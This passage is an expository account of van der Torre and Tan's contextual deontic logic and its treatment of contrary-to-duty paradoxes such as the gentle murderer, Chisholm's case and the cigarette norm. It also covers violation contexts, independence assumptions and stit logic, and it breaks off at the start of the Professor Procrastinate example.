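In CT4O this becomes the requirement that (a ∧ b ∧ ¬c) → □(b → a) holds in every world. If someone fulfils the duty in a world where the exception doesn't apply, then no world at least as good contains a violation. Since the definition covers all worlds, a contextual obligation is true either everywhere in a model or nowhere.

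An ordinary norm has no exceptions, so its third place contains ⊥, a sentence that is never true. The resulting formula, O(a|b\⊥), is the same as a phase-1 obligation.

Von Wright had already seen why we can't require every world that fulfils a duty to be better than every world that violates it. Suppose we ought to be polite and we ought to be helpful. Under that requirement, the first duty would make a polite but unhelpful act better than a rude but helpful one, and the second would make it worse, so no model could contain both acts. The 1997 definition avoids this by letting the two acts be incomparable.

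The definition also settles Prakken and Sergot's case of the killer and the cigarettes, which the Hansson-Lewis logics left open. Under this definition, the norm against offering cigarettes requires comparing every world with a cigarette to every world without one, including worlds with a killing. A killing with a cigarette can't be at least as good as a killing without one, so killers ought not to offer cigarettes either. However, a killing without a cigarette and a cigarette without a killing must be incomparable, since each breaks one norm and keeps the other, although most people would say that the killing is worse.

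Duties under different conditions don't always imply an unconditional duty. An old argument for disarmament runs as follows. If there is a nuclear war, we will all be dead whether or not we are armed, so we may as well save the money. If there is no war, weapons are a waste. Either way, we should disarm. In van der Torre's approach, both conditional duties can be true and the conclusion false, because an armed peace may be better than a war without weapons. Van der Torre regards this as an advantage, since the argument doesn't account for the fact that disarming may affect whether there is a war.

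If no world has a, b and ¬c together, there is nothing to compare, so O(a|b\c) is trivially true, even when a is impossible. The thesis therefore adds a stricter version, which also requires at least one world with a, b and ¬c, so that one can fulfil the duty without the exception applying. The solutions of the paradoxes need this stricter version. A third version requires that one can violate the duty too.

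### Weakening creates an exception

The most important rule of the logic concerns weakening:

**From O(a₁ ∧ a₂|b\c), infer O(a₁|b\c ∨ ¬a₂).**

We may drop part of a duty, but the failure of the dropped part becomes an exception to what is left.

To prove this, let w be a world that fulfils the new obligation without falling under its exception. Then a₁, a₂ and b are true in w and c is false, so w also fulfils the original obligation. Now let v be a world where b is true and a₁ is false. Then "a₁ and a₂" is also false in v, so v violates the original obligation. The premise therefore implies that v is not at least as good as w, which is what we had to show.

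Without the new exception, we would also have to consider worlds where a₁ holds and a₂ doesn't. These violate the original obligation, and the premise doesn't imply that they are better than other worlds that violate it.

Van der Torre finds this link between weakening and exceptions surprising, because exceptions normally belong to default logic. Here nobody has declared an exception, and no second norm conflicts with the first.

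We can strengthen the condition of an obligation, inferring O(a|b ∧ d\c) from O(a|b\c), provided that some world has a, b, d and ¬c. Nothing else needs to be proved, because adding d only removes worlds from the comparison. We can also combine two duties that have the same condition and the same exception, or enlarge an exception, as long as it remains possible to fulfil the resulting duty outside the exception.

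These rules offer a middle course in the older dispute about weakening. Prakken and Sergot insisted that someone who must not kill must be able to infer that he must not kill by strangling. The rules still allow this inference, in the form O(¬strangle|⊤\kill), which means that Smith ought not to strangle Jones unless he kills him. The exception is less absurd than it sounds, because it affects only worlds where Smith doesn't strangle Jones and so amounts to killing him in some other way. The formula implies that strangling is never as good as not killing, but leaves open whether strangling is worse than shooting.

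Ross's paradox becomes less harmful too. From "you ought to mail the letter" we can infer O(mail ∨ burn|⊤\¬mail), a duty to mail or burn it unless you don't mail it. With ordinary weakening and restricted strengthening, we could then conclude that if you don't mail the letter, you ought to mail it or burn it, which in that case means burning it. The exception blocks this inference, because it would require a world in which you both mail the letter and don't mail it.

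### The shopper's duties

We can now go through the shopper's case again:

1. O(apples ∨ pears|⊤\⊥): she ought to buy apples or pears (premise).
2. O(¬apples|⊤\⊥): she ought not to buy apples (premise).
3. O(¬apples ∧ pears|⊤\⊥): she ought to buy pears and no apples (combining lines 1 and 2).
4. O(pears|⊤\apples): she ought to buy pears, unless she buys apples (weakening).

Line 4 is a sensible conclusion. To strengthen its condition to "she buys apples", we would need a world in which she buys pears and apples but doesn't buy apples. There is no such world, so we can't derive O(pears|apples\apples). Strengthening line 3 before weakening it is also impossible, because we would need a world in which she both buys apples and buys none. But line 4 still applies in the morning, or when the shop is crowded, because she can buy pears without apples then.

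This shows only that two particular derivations fail. To rule out all others, van der Torre and Tan describe a model, with four kinds of world, in which both rules are true and the unwanted duty is false.

| World | Position in the ordering |
|---|---|
| Pears only | better than all the others |
| Apples only | below "pears only"; exactly as good as "apples and pears" |
| Apples and pears | below "pears only"; exactly as good as "apples only" |
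| Neither | below "pears only"; incomparable with both worlds that have apples |

The first rule is true because "neither" is not at least as good as any of the other worlds. The second is true because no world with apples is at least as good as "pears only" or "neither". Buying nothing breaks the first rule and keeps the second, while buying apples does the reverse. Under the first rule, buying nothing can't be as good as buying apples, and under the second, buying apples can't be as good as buying nothing, so the two must be incomparable.

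Line 4 is also true in this model, since no world without pears is as good as "pears only".

Now suppose she buys apples. Pears are also obligatory only if "apples only" is not as good as "apples and pears", but the two are equally good. Adding an exception c doesn't help. If c covers "apples and pears", no world is left in which she could fulfil the obligation, and if it doesn't, the comparison fails as before. So O(pears|apples\c) is false whatever c is.

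### The murderer and the neighbour

Van der Torre and Tan work out only the shopper's case and remark that it is easy to verify the others. The gentle murderer, with k for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith kills Jones gently", goes as follows:

1. O(¬k|⊤\⊥): he ought not to kill (premise).
2. O(g|k\⊥): if he kills, he ought to do it gently (premise).
3. O(¬g|⊤\k): he ought not to kill gently, unless he kills (weakening, from line 1).

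Line 3 follows because not killing is equivalent to not killing gently and not killing at all. Dropping the second part leaves an obligation not to kill gently, with killing as an exception. In the old paradox, the next step added k to the condition, which implied that if Smith kills Jones, he should not do so gently. That step is now blocked because it requires a world in which Smith both kills Jones and doesn't kill him.

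The three-world ranking from the Hansson-Lewis logics still makes both premises true. It puts peace first, then the gentle killing, then the brutal one. A duty not to be gentle, given that he kills, would hold only if the gentle killing were not as good as the brutal one. The gentle killing is better, so this duty is false whatever the exception.

Chisholm's example needs deontic detachment as well. With h for "he goes to help" and t for "he tells them he is coming", we want to get from O(h|⊤\⊥) and O(t|h\⊥) to O(h ∧ t|⊤\⊥), a duty to go and tell them. This follows from the definition. Take any world w in which he goes and tells them, and any world v in which he doesn't do both. There are two cases:

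- He stays at home in v. Then v is not at least as good as w, because he ought to go and in w he does.
- He goes in v without telling them. Then v is not at least as good as w, because if he goes he ought to tell them, and in w he does.

Either way, v is not at least as good as w, so he ought to go and tell them. The same argument works if the two norms share an exception.

Weakening then gives O(t|⊤\¬h), a duty to tell them unless he stays at home. We can't strengthen this duty to cover the case where he stays at home, so it never conflicts with the norm that he ought not to tell them in that case.

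This also handles the changed versions of the story that specificity couldn't. Without the norm against telling, the derivation still fails at the same point, because an exception created by weakening blocks it. If the man has to help only when his neighbours have invited him (i), we get O(t|i\¬h), which again doesn't apply to an invited man who stays at home.

The 1997 definition, however, is more demanding than the Hansson-Lewis one. Under Hansson-Lewis, the ranking that satisfied Chisholm's norms put staying at home without telling above going without telling. The 1997 definition rules this out, because O(h|⊤\⊥) means that no world in which he stays at home is at least as good as any world in which he goes. The model in van der Torre and Tan's later paper ranks going and telling first, then going without telling, then staying at home without telling, and last staying at home after telling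 them he would come. Anyone who thinks an unannounced visit is worse than no visit would have to write the first norm with an exception, as O(h|⊤\¬t).

### Is the third place necessary?

Contextual obligations are closely related to older obligations that depend only on the best worlds, through a weak form of Hansson-Lewis obligation that allows for incomparable worlds. If there are no endless sequences of better and better worlds, O(a|b) is true in the weak form when a holds throughout some group of equally good b-worlds and no other b-world is better than them. There may be several such groups, so contradictory obligations can both be true.

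Van der Torre and Tan show that the contextual obligation O(a|b\c) is true exactly when the weak obligation O(a|b′) is true for every condition b′ that implies b and is compatible with "a and not c". This result assumes that no two worlds in the model agree on all the basic facts, and that the duty can be fulfilled without the exception applying.

Suppose first that O(a|b\c) is true, and take any such b′. Some b′-world has a and ¬c, and no violating b′-world is at least as good as it, so the weak obligation is true. Now suppose that O(a|b\c) is false. Then some violating world is at least as good as some world that fulfils the duty outside the exception. Let b′ be a description that fits only these two worlds. Given b′, the violating world is at least as good as the only alternative, so the weak obligation is false.

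For the shopper, O(pears|⊤\apples) means that pears are obligatory under every condition that leaves her able to buy pears without apples. The 1997 logic tests a duty under all the relevant conditions at once, whereas Hansson and Lewis tested it under one condition at a time, so they couldn't infer that it held under others.

Van der Torre writes that contextual obligations make the logic significantly more expressive than its two-phase predecessor, but adds in a footnote that they can be defined in terms of the predecessor's phase-1 obligations. The truth condition makes O(a|b\c) equivalent to the two-place obligation O(a|b ∧ ¬(a ∧ c)). The new condition excludes exactly those worlds in which a holds and the exception applies, and leaves the violations as they were.

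So the footnote is right, but the claim about expressive power is wrong. "She ought to buy pears, unless she buys apples" expresses the same obligation as "given that she doesn't buy both, she ought to buy pears".

The contextual obligation to buy pears unless apples are bought, O(pears|⊤\apples), is stronger than the obligation to buy pears if apples are not bought, O(pears|¬apples). O(pears|¬apples) only compares buying pears with buying nothing, while O(pears|⊤\apples) also implies that buying only apples is not as good as buying only pears. The contextual obligation is still weaker than an unconditional duty to buy pears.

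The notation makes reasoning convenient because every conclusion can serve as a premise. Take the rule that anyone who buys pears should bring a bag, O(bag|pears\⊥). We enlarge its exception to match that of O(pears|⊤\apples), which we already have, and get O(bag|pears\apples). Detachment then combines the two into O(bag ∧ pears|⊤\apples). To keep only the bag, we weaken this to O(bag|⊤\apples ∨ ¬pears), so a shopper should bring a bag unless she buys apples or doesn't buy pears. The exceptions get longer as the derivation goes on, but we never have to return to the original premises.

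### Exceptions and default rules

Van der Torre and Tan introduce the "unless" clause as an analogue of the justification in Reiter's default rules. In the contextual obligation O(a|b\c), b is the prerequisite, "not c" is the justification (like "not a penguin" in the rule about birds) and a is the conclusion.

A default rule, however, takes us from what we believe about Tweety to a new belief about Tweety, whereas a contextual obligation is a sentence that is true or false in a model and that we derive from other obligations. If we learn that the shopper has bought apples, O(pears|⊤\apples) remains true but gives her no reason to buy pears now. The consistency checks differ too, since Reiter's rules check a justification against what we believe, while the 1997 logic checks whether someone fulfils the duty outside its exception in some possible world.

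Contextual obligations also differ from Reiter defaults in their "commitment to justifications", which van der Torre and Tan mention only in passing. Suppose one rule is to take an umbrella unless the forecast is wrong, and another is to wear sandals unless the forecast is right. If these are Reiter defaults and we know nothing about the forecast, both apply, because each justification by itself is consistent with our beliefs. We then take an umbrella and wear sandals, relying on two assumptions that can't both be true. To combine the corresponding contextual obligations, we would have to give them a common exception, "the forecast is wrong or right". This exception covers every world, so the combined duty doesn't follow.

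For van der Torre and Tan, contextual obligations are defeasible in Alchourrón's sense, because an obligation that holds under one condition may not hold under a stronger one. They insist that this has nothing to do with abnormal circumstances, such as a penguin being an exception to the rule that birds fly. A shopper who buys apples isn't an exception who is excused from her obligation.

### One norm or two

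The exceptions depend on how the norms are written. Suppose a legislator forbids killing and offering cigarettes in two separate norms. Each has ⊥ in its third place, so the cigarette norm also applies to killers. If the legislator instead writes one norm against both, O(¬kill ∧ ¬cigarette|⊤\⊥), we can still derive a duty not to offer cigarettes, but only by weakening the combined norm. The result is O(¬cigarette|⊤\kill), which doesn't apply to someone who breaks the combined norm by killing. Standard deontic logic, by contrast, treats the two formulations as equivalent.

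This favours writing two norms for the cigarettes but only one for Belzer's Reykjavik scenario, in which the agent must keep a secret from Reagan and Gorbachev. With two separate prohibitions, the one about Gorbachev still applies after the agent has told Reagan, and it clashes with the duty to tell Gorbachev too. The logic permits such dilemmas by making the two outcomes incomparable, which leaves the agent without guidance. A single prohibition against telling either man avoids the clash, because the duty not to tell Gorbachev then has an exception for the case where the agent has told Reagan.

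In a note to *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan conclude that premises encode more than obligations. Someone who writes two norms instead of one also implicitly assumes that breaking the first does not affect the second.

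## Violation contexts and independence: the logic of 1999 to 2003

In the second version of contextual deontic logic, van der Torre turned the assumption that breaking one norm does not affect another into a statement that can serve as a premise. He presented the idea at a conference on context in 1999 and published a fuller version in 2003, as part of a case for using deontic logic in multi-agent systems. He mainly asked how to proceed once an agent has violated a norm or an exception has defeated it.

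A contrary-to-duty norm, such as the duty to kill gently, covers only part of what Smith ought to do if he kills. The harder part is working out which other norms still apply to him. Smith's violation context is the set of situations in which he has broken the norm against killing. In that context the norm can no longer guide him, but he presumably still has duties about theft, taxes and cigarettes, and a logic should let us derive them.

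### Up and down

Prakken and Sergot had already asked how duties pass from one context to another. Their first system, from the mid-1990s, contained two inheritance principles, Up and Down, which Repplinger (2010) summarizes in *Contrary-to-duty Obligations*.

According to Up, if b is permitted and a is obligatory given b, then a is obligatory in general. Equivalently, if a is obligatory given b but not in general, then b is forbidden. So a context can add a new duty only to regulate a violation.

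This looks too strong at first, because people may drive and drivers ought to wear seat belts, but it doesn't follow that everyone ought to wear one. The solution is to write the seat-belt rule as an ordinary conditional, under which anyone who drives has an unqualified duty to wear a belt, and to keep the contextual notation for violations. In the Hansson-Lewis logics, only a weaker form of Up is valid: if b is permitted and a is obligatory given b, then a is at least permitted.

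Down goes in the other direction. If a is obligatory in general, it is also obligatory given b, provided that two conditions hold:

- It is still possible to comply with a when b is the case.
- It is possible to violate a without b being the case.

The first condition removes duties that nobody can fulfil any more. The second removes duties whose violation always involves b, because the rules for b already deal with them. Here is what happens to three of Smith's duties when b is "Smith kills Jones".

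| General duty | Can a killer still comply? | Can one violate it without killing? | Does it carry over to killers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to kill | no | no | no |
| Not to kill gently | yes, by killing brutally | no | no |
| Not to offer cigarettes | yes | yes | yes |

So the gentle murderer causes no contradiction, and killers ought not to offer cigarettes. If a legislator adds that killers should offer their victims a cigarette first, the norms contradict each other. Prakken and Sergot call this case the considerate assassin, and they wanted it to produce a contradiction.

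Down also works when one violation context lies inside another. In an example Repplinger discusses, children should not cycle on the street. If they do, they should keep to the left, and if they don't keep to the left, they should at least keep to the extreme right. Once they are cycling on the street and not on the left, they can no longer comply with the first two norms, so neither carries over and only the duty to keep to the extreme right remains.

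### How an unrelated norm interferes

The principle fails when there are several primary obligations. Prakken and Sergot credit van der Torre with pointing out cases where it gives unacceptable results. According to Repplinger, the flaw is that irrelevant duties can pass down into a violation context. Combining the gentle murderer with the norm about cigarettes shows this. Let k stand for "Smith kills Jones", g for "Smith kills Jones gently" and c for "Smith offers a cigarette".

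1. O(¬k|⊤): he ought not to kill (premise).
2. O(¬c|⊤): he ought not to offer a cigarette (premise).
3. O(¬g|⊤): he ought not to kill gently (weakening, from line 1).
4. O(¬g ∧ ¬c|⊤): he ought neither to kill gently nor to offer a cigarette (combining lines 2 and 3).
5. O(¬g ∧ ¬c|k): given that he kills, he ought to do neither (Down, from line 4).
6. O(¬g|k): given that he kills, he ought not to do it gently (weakening, from line 5).

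Down blocks the duty in line 3 from carrying over by itself, because nobody can kill gently without killing. But the combined duty in line 4 passes both tests. A killer can comply with it by killing brutally and not offering a cigarette, and anyone can violate it without killing, by offering one. Line 6 therefore follows and contradicts the norm that killers ought to be gentle, so the rule about cigarettes brings back Forrester's paradox.

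Repplinger writes that Prakken and Sergot suggested an ad hoc repair but would have preferred to index each duty by its source. The labels in labelled deontic logic serve much the same purpose. The label of line 4 would include ¬k, which shows that the duty rests partly on a norm that killers have already broken.

In their later paper, Prakken and Sergot prove that Down can't work in any Hansson-Lewis logic. Suppose Smith breaks exactly one of two norms, the norm against killing and the norm against offering cigarettes. The norm against killing passes both tests, since he can comply with it in this context by offering a cigarette and not killing Jones, and he could violate it outside this context by breaking both norms. The norm against offering cigarettes passes for the same reasons. Both norms therefore carry over, so given that Smith breaks exactly one norm, he ought to break neither.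 He can't fulfil that duty in this context, and a Hansson-Lewis logic doesn't allow impossible duties.

The same argument applies to any two norms that people can break separately or together, which includes most pairs of norms in a real rulebook. Changing the tests wouldn't help either, because no fixed condition on a duty and a context can determine whether the duty carries over. That depends on which other duties might carry over with it, and another norm could always interfere.

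### Counting violations

Prakken and Sergot next built inheritance into the ranking of worlds. They compared worlds by the duties violated in each and gave priority to duties from more ideal contexts. It is then better to keep a general norm and break a contrary-to-duty norm than to do the reverse.

At first they counted every duty that holds in the model, including those that follow from others. This ruled out the gentle murderer case. The norm against killing implies both a duty not to kill gently and a duty not to kill brutally. Gentle and brutal killings each violate a different one of these duties, so neither can rank above the other, and Smith can't have a duty to be gentle.

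They therefore counted only the norms that a lawmaker explicitly states. A gentle killing now breaks only the norm against killing, while a brutal killing breaks two norms and is therefore worse. Likewise, killing without offering a cigarette breaks one norm and killing while offering one breaks two, so killers ought not to offer cigarettes.

The result depends on the whole list of norms, as the failure of Down suggested. Suppose the lawmaker adds a third general norm, that nobody may kill without offering a cigarette. Every killer breaks the norm against killing. A killer who offers a cigarette also breaks the norm against offering one, while a killer who doesn't offer one breaks the new norm. Neither set of violations contains the other, so the two killings become incomparable and we can no longer conclude that killers ought not to offer cigarettes. The reasoning is non-monotonic because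 adding a norm can remove a conclusion.

It also matters whether a norm is stated or left implicit. Suppose a cottage must have no dog, but if there is a dog, it must be a poodle. These rules are consistent, like those in the gentle murderer example. A ban on poodles already follows from the ban on dogs, but Prakken and Sergot think that stating it makes the rules inconsistent, because the poodle rule then requires something explicitly forbidden. They give a similar example in which a door must be red, must be left unpainted if it isn't red, and must not be left unpainted. They were reluctant to make logic depend on what people state explicitly, and wrote that they had "avoided it for as long as possible".

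Their intuition about the poodle plausibly describes how people read rules. Lawmakers seldom repeat themselves without a reason, so a separate ban on poodles suggests that poodles are objectionable in their own right. But then the extra rule adds information about how bad poodles are compared with other dogs, and one could state that directly.

### Independence as a premise

Van der Torre's logic combines two traditional deontic logics and adds independence assumptions. Deontic independence, central to the 1999 version, allows us to derive the obligations, prohibitions and permissions of one violation context from those of another. The 2003 version pairs it with factual independence.

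Both values and facts matter here, as two informal examples show. Whether there is a dog at a cottage may affect whether a warning sign is good, even though people can put up signs with or without dogs. This is a connection between values. The connection between killing gently and killing is factual, since nobody can kill gently without killing, whatever anyone thinks of either act.

Researchers on default reasoning called a similar problem irrelevance. Birds fly and birds are small, but penguins don't fly. We want to conclude that Frank the penguin is small even though he is an exception to the rule about flying. Prakken and Sergot note the parallel with duties after a violation and warn that such reasoning is notoriously hard to formalise. In decision theory, preferences about one matter are independent of another if they stay the same however the other turns out. Van der Torre cites Fahiem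 Bacchus and Adam Grove, who used this idea in 1996 for decisions without precise numerical values.

The cigarette case illustrates this with ordinary Hansson-Lewis obligations. Smith ought not to kill, and he ought not to offer cigarettes. We can assume for simplicity that no two of the four possible worlds are equally good. Both norms then hold exactly when the world with neither a killing nor a cigarette ranks first. The other three worlds can come in any order, which gives six possible rankings.

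| Ranking, from best to worst | Best world with a killing |
|---|---|
| Neither, cigarette only, killing only, both | killing only |
| Neither, killing only, cigarette only, both | killing only |
| Neither, killing only, both, cigarette only | killing only |
| Neither, cigarette only, both, killing only | both |
| Neither, both, cigarette only, killing only | both |
| Neither, both, killing only, cigarette only | both |

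The fourth ranking is the one that showed the weakness of the Hansson-Lewis logics, because under it a killer ought to offer a cigarette.

Now assume that killing does not affect whether offering a cigarette is worse than not offering one. Without a killing, offering a cigarette is worse, because "neither" ranks above "cigarette only". By the assumption, it must also be worse with a killing, so "killing only" must rank above "both". This excludes the last three rankings. In each of the others, the duty not to offer a cigarette also applies to a killer.

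The third ranking is still odd, because offering a cigarette is worse there than killing someone and offering him a cigarette. A second assumption, that cigarettes have no bearing on whether killing is worse than not killing, excludes it. "Cigarette only" must then rank above "both", so only the first two rankings remain. They differ in whether it is worse to kill or to offer a cigarette, which independence doesn't settle and needn't.

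The 1997 logic of van der Torre and Tan excludes the fourth ranking without any extra assumption. But it also excludes the other five, because it makes "killing only" and "cigarette only" incomparable, while each of the six rankings puts one above the other. The duty therefore carries over, but we cannot add that killing is worse than offering a cigarette. With a separate independence assumption, the duty carries over and we can still rank killing as worse.

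### Assumptions one can refuse

Once the assumption is explicit, we can also leave it out. Belzer's Reykjavik scenario, in which an agent must keep a secret from Reagan and Gorbachev, has nearly the same form as the considerate assassin.

| | Considerate assassin | Reykjavik |
|---|---|---|
| First norm | don't kill | don't tell Reagan |
| Second norm | don't offer a cigarette | don't tell Gorbachev |
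| If the agent breaks the first norm | offer a cigarette | tell Gorbachev |

(The Reykjavik scenario has a further norm, for an agent who tells Gorbachev first.)

Prakken and Sergot regard the assassin's norms as contradictory, at least on the reading that interests them. Most readers would call the Reykjavik norms consistent, since it may be worse for one leader to know the secret than for both to know it. No rule based only on the form of the norms can produce both results. If we count violations of explicit norms, as Prakken and Sergot propose, the Reykjavik norms are also contradictory unless we merge the two prohibitions into one.

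An independence assumption can distinguish the two cases. We can assume that killing has no bearing on cigarettes without assuming that telling Reagan has no bearing on telling Gorbachev. The Hansson-Lewis norms for Reykjavik are then all true if telling neither man ranks first, telling both second, and telling only one last.

This seems a better place for the disagreement than the rules of inference. Prakken and Sergot themselves say there is nothing incoherent about the reading on which a killer ought to offer a cigarette. Someone who reads the norms that way and someone who doesn't can use the same logic and disagree about one premise.

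Other logicians continued to look for a general rule. Lou Goble proposed a weakened form of rational monotonicity, the principle that a duty carries over to any added circumstance that is permitted. Straßer (2010), in *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas*, found this solution suboptimal and still described the proper restriction of strengthening as a central problem for dyadic deontic logics.

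Explicit assumptions can also help to explain a conclusion. In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent aim to use logic to answer questions such as why a norm applies or why one should do one thing rather than another. They add factual detachment and non-monotonic reasoning to Lennart Åqvist's dyadic logics and test the result on legal examples. In the cigarette case, a full explanation of why the norm still applies to a killer would have to mention the assumption that killing makes no difference to it.

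### From a list of norms to assumptions

Listing every pair of unrelated matters in a legal code would be tedious, so van der Torre derives the independence assumptions from the "explicit manner of presentation", his term for how the lawmaker has written the norms. We can derive them in different ways, and the choice lets us represent different notions of violability and defeasibility.

According to a reviewer of van der Torre's 2003 article, the logic was inspired by a distinction between two ways a norm may be defeasible. A norm may hold in ordinary circumstances but not in exceptional ones, such as when a cottage is by the sea, which is unusual but perfectly acceptable. It may also hold in ideal situations but not in worse ones, such as when library books are overdue, which is common but falls short of the ideal. Van der Torre's earlier distinction between cancelling and overshadowing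 separates the same two cases.

Three simple policies illustrate how much depends on the derivation. They are examples of the general idea and not van der Torre's own definitions.

We assume that a norm is independent of every added circumstance unless that circumstance violates some norm. Smith's duty not to offer cigarettes then holds in the morning and in the rain, but we can't tell whether it still holds if he kills someone, because killing violates a norm. The Hansson-Lewis logics are similarly cautious.

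We assume that two norms are independent if the lawmaker wrote them separately and people can break either one without breaking the other. Under this assumption, Smith's duty about cigarettes still holds after the killing. If the lawmaker adds that killers should offer a cigarette, the norms contradict each other.

Another policy is to give way to a special rule. It starts from the second policy but drops an assumption wherever a norm for the new circumstance requires the opposite. The duty not to offer a cigarette still holds after the killing if no norm deals with killers and cigarettes. But if the lawmaker adds that killers should offer one, the new norm overrides that duty without contradiction.

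The third policy suits a cottage whose owner must not have a fence, but must have a white one if there is a dog. The ban on fences still applies on rainy days and to cottages with an overgrown garden, but not to cottages with a dog. Under the second policy, a dog owner would be required both to have a fence and not to have one.

The choice is less clear for violations. The third policy accepts the norms of both Reykjavik and the considerate assassin, and the second accepts neither. A lawmaker who wants to treat the two cases differently has to overrule the policy in one of them, and can do so because the assumptions are separate statements.

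We can't tell from a dropped assumption alone whether the new circumstance cancels the general norm or only overshadows it, so that alone isn't enough to decide who owes a fine.

### The paradoxes in terms of independence

Van der Torre used violation contexts and independence to reanalyse the well-known paradoxes. In the gentle murderer, the harmful step carries the duty not to kill gently over to the case where Smith kills. That step is blocked because it requires gentle killing to be independent of killing, which it isn't. The cigarette norm is independent of killing, so it can carry over without the other duty. This avoids the derivation that made Down fail, in which the two duties carried over together as one.

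The shopper who must buy apples or pears, and must not buy apples, has a duty to buy pears. The first rule mentions both fruits, so whether pears matter depends on whether she buys apples. We therefore have no grounds for applying the duty to buy pears once she has bought apples.

Chisholm's paradox is more revealing, because inheritance can cause trouble there even when nobody breaks a rule. Prakken and Sergot use a version without any passage of time:

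- There must be no dog.
- If there is no dog, there must be no warning sign.
- If there is a dog, there must be a warning sign.

They treat the second rule as an ordinary conditional and the third as a rule for a violation context. Suppose the owner is obedient and has no dog. Factual detachment gives a duty to have no sign. If this duty carries over to the context where there is a dog, we get a duty to have no sign given a dog. This contradicts the third rule, so the rules become inconsistent because the owner followed the first one.

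Prakken and Sergot consider two remedies. One is to make the third rule come into force only if there is a dog. The other is to find a principle of inheritance that blocks this step but allows the harmless ones, which they say is not straightforward. Independence assumptions make the second remedy feasible. The duty to have no sign came from a rule about cottages without dogs, so the rules show that signs are not independent of dogs. The norm against cigarettes has no such condition, so it can still apply to killers.

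### Equivalent rulebooks

If independence assumptions depend on how a lawmaker writes the norms, then logically equivalent rulebooks may have different consequences. As in the 1997 logic, a code with two norms, "don't kill" and "don't offer cigarettes", can have different consequences from a code with the single norm "neither kill nor offer cigarettes". If separate norms are treated as independent, the first code implies that killers still ought not to offer cigarettes, while the second doesn't determine whether they ought not to.

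This is a serious objection for legal applications. People who revise a statute often merge or split clauses to make it easier to read, without expecting to change anyone's duties. Parent and van der Torre (2017) list "replacements of equivalents" among ten properties they consider desirable for any method of reasoning about normative systems. In its narrow sense, this means that we may reword a norm as long as its logical content stays the same. Reading off independence assumptions needn't violate that requirement, because rewording the ban on cigarettes leaves two separate norms in the first code. Merging the norms is a larger change, and a logic that allows rewording may still be sensitive to merging.

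Prakken and Sergot's method of counting violations is sensitive in the same way. In that method and in the 1997 logic, the number of norms affects the result directly, through the ranking or the rules of inference, whereas in the 2003 approach it does so through assumptions that we can inspect. Once we add "killing has no bearing on cigarettes" to both codes as a premise, they again have the same consequences for killers.

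So the objection applies to deriving the assumptions from the text of the norms, and has little force against reasoning with them. That derivation is still hard to do without, because otherwise someone who knows what the lawmaker meant would have to supply the assumptions. An editor who merges the two norms to shorten the code would have to notice that the assumption has disappeared and restore it by hand.

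## What the logic leaves out: time, action, priorities and the norms themselves

In their 1997 paper, van der Torre and Tan deliberately leave actions, time and individuals out of their logic. A contextual obligation relates sentences such as "there is a fence" and "the fence is white". It can't express who must act, when they must act, or what they are able to do. Separating times or agents doesn't solve the gentle murderer or the cottage rules, and Pigozzi and van der Torre still argue in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (2017) that both can distract from the core of the contrary-to-duty problem. In his thesis, van der Torre claims that the problems he studies would all reappear in a sufficiently rich logic of actions, and that his solutions would work there too.

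That is a good reason to study one problem in isolation, but an agent that has to act on its obligations also needs what the logic leaves out.

### Deadlines

Suppose you ought to visit your aunt, and by Wednesday you haven't. The formula O(visit|⊤\⊥) can't determine whether you have violated the obligation, because the possible worlds of the 1997 logic don't represent time. In each world you either visit your aunt or you don't. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss someone who is willing to visit a relative but always puts it off, and conclude that every obligation to act should have a deadline. If yours is Sunday, you haven't violated the obligation on Wednesday, but you will have if you still haven't visited by Monday.

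Time also affects what a condition means. The formula O(¬on|on) can record a violation, that the light is on and shouldn't be, or it can be an ordinary instruction to turn the light off if it is on. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, call these the violability interpretation and the temporal interpretation. They consider the violability interpretation more expressive because it can still represent the instruction if we use separate letters for "the light is on now" and "the light is on at the next moment". This works for a light switch, but we need new letters for every moment that matters.

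Van der Torre's thesis has a similar example, "you are smoking and you shouldn't be". This may mean that you have broken a rule, which depends on the options you had before you lit the cigarette, or that you should stop, which depends on the options you have now. Van der Torre treats the two readings as independent. For instance, a driver who should never have entered a motorway may now have a duty to keep moving.

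### Choices with an uncertain outcome

The best-known logic with both choices and time is the logic of "seeing to it that", or stit logic. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed it in 1988, and John Horty studied obligations in it at length in a 2001 book. Stit logic represents time as a tree, with a single past and many possible futures. Each complete path through the tree is called a history. An agent's choice rules out some histories but usually leaves several. The agent sees to it that something is the case if it holds in every remaining history.

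Horty uses a gambling example to show that a duty to do something is more than a duty that something be the case. An agent has five dollars and can bet it.

| Choice | What happens | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | she wins | 10 |
| Bet | she loses | 0 |
| Refuse | nothing | 5 |

In a Hansson-Lewis logic, an agent deciding whether to bet ought to bet, because she bets in the best outcome. This is poor advice for someone who doesn't know the odds. Horty instead compares the choices, and counts one as better than another if each of its outcomes is at least as good as every outcome of the other, and the reverse doesn't hold. Betting may turn out better or worse than refusing, so the agent has no duty either way.

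The 1997 logic also yields neither a duty to bet nor a duty to refuse. A duty to bet would require that refusing is never as good as betting, but refusing leaves five dollars and a lost bet leaves none. A duty to refuse fails because a winning bet leaves ten dollars. Like Horty's rule, the definition compares all the outcomes on one side with all those on the other, so it avoids the mistake without representing actions.

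Betting and winning is better than anything else that can happen, so O(bet ∧ win|⊤\⊥) is true and the agent ought to bet and win. We can weaken this to O(bet|⊤\¬win), a duty to bet unless she doesn't win. Neither formula helps her decide whether to bet, because she can't choose to win and won't know whether the exception applies until she has made the bet.

Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a simple remedy that divides the basic sentences into those an agent controls and those nobody controls, and allows obligations only about the first kind. We may prefer sunshine, for example, but we don't say that the sun ought to shine. This removes the duty to win, but the contextual duty to bet would need the same restriction on its "unless" clause. Stit logic doesn't need a separate list of what agents control, because the tree already shows that neither choice guarantees a win.

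The uncertainty may also come from another agent. In Horty's driving example, two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and they collide unless exactly one driver swerves. Neither driver can know what the other will do, so neither has a duty to swerve or a duty to continue. If both continue and crash, however, one of them may afterwards truthfully say "I ought to have swerved". Horty accepts both judgements. The driver may regret her choice, but nobody can blame her, since either choice could have led to a collision.

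### Professor Procrastinate

An example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter combines choice with delay. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. If he accepts, however, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. Horty gives the outcomes these values:

| | Writes the review | Doesn't write it |
|---|---|---|
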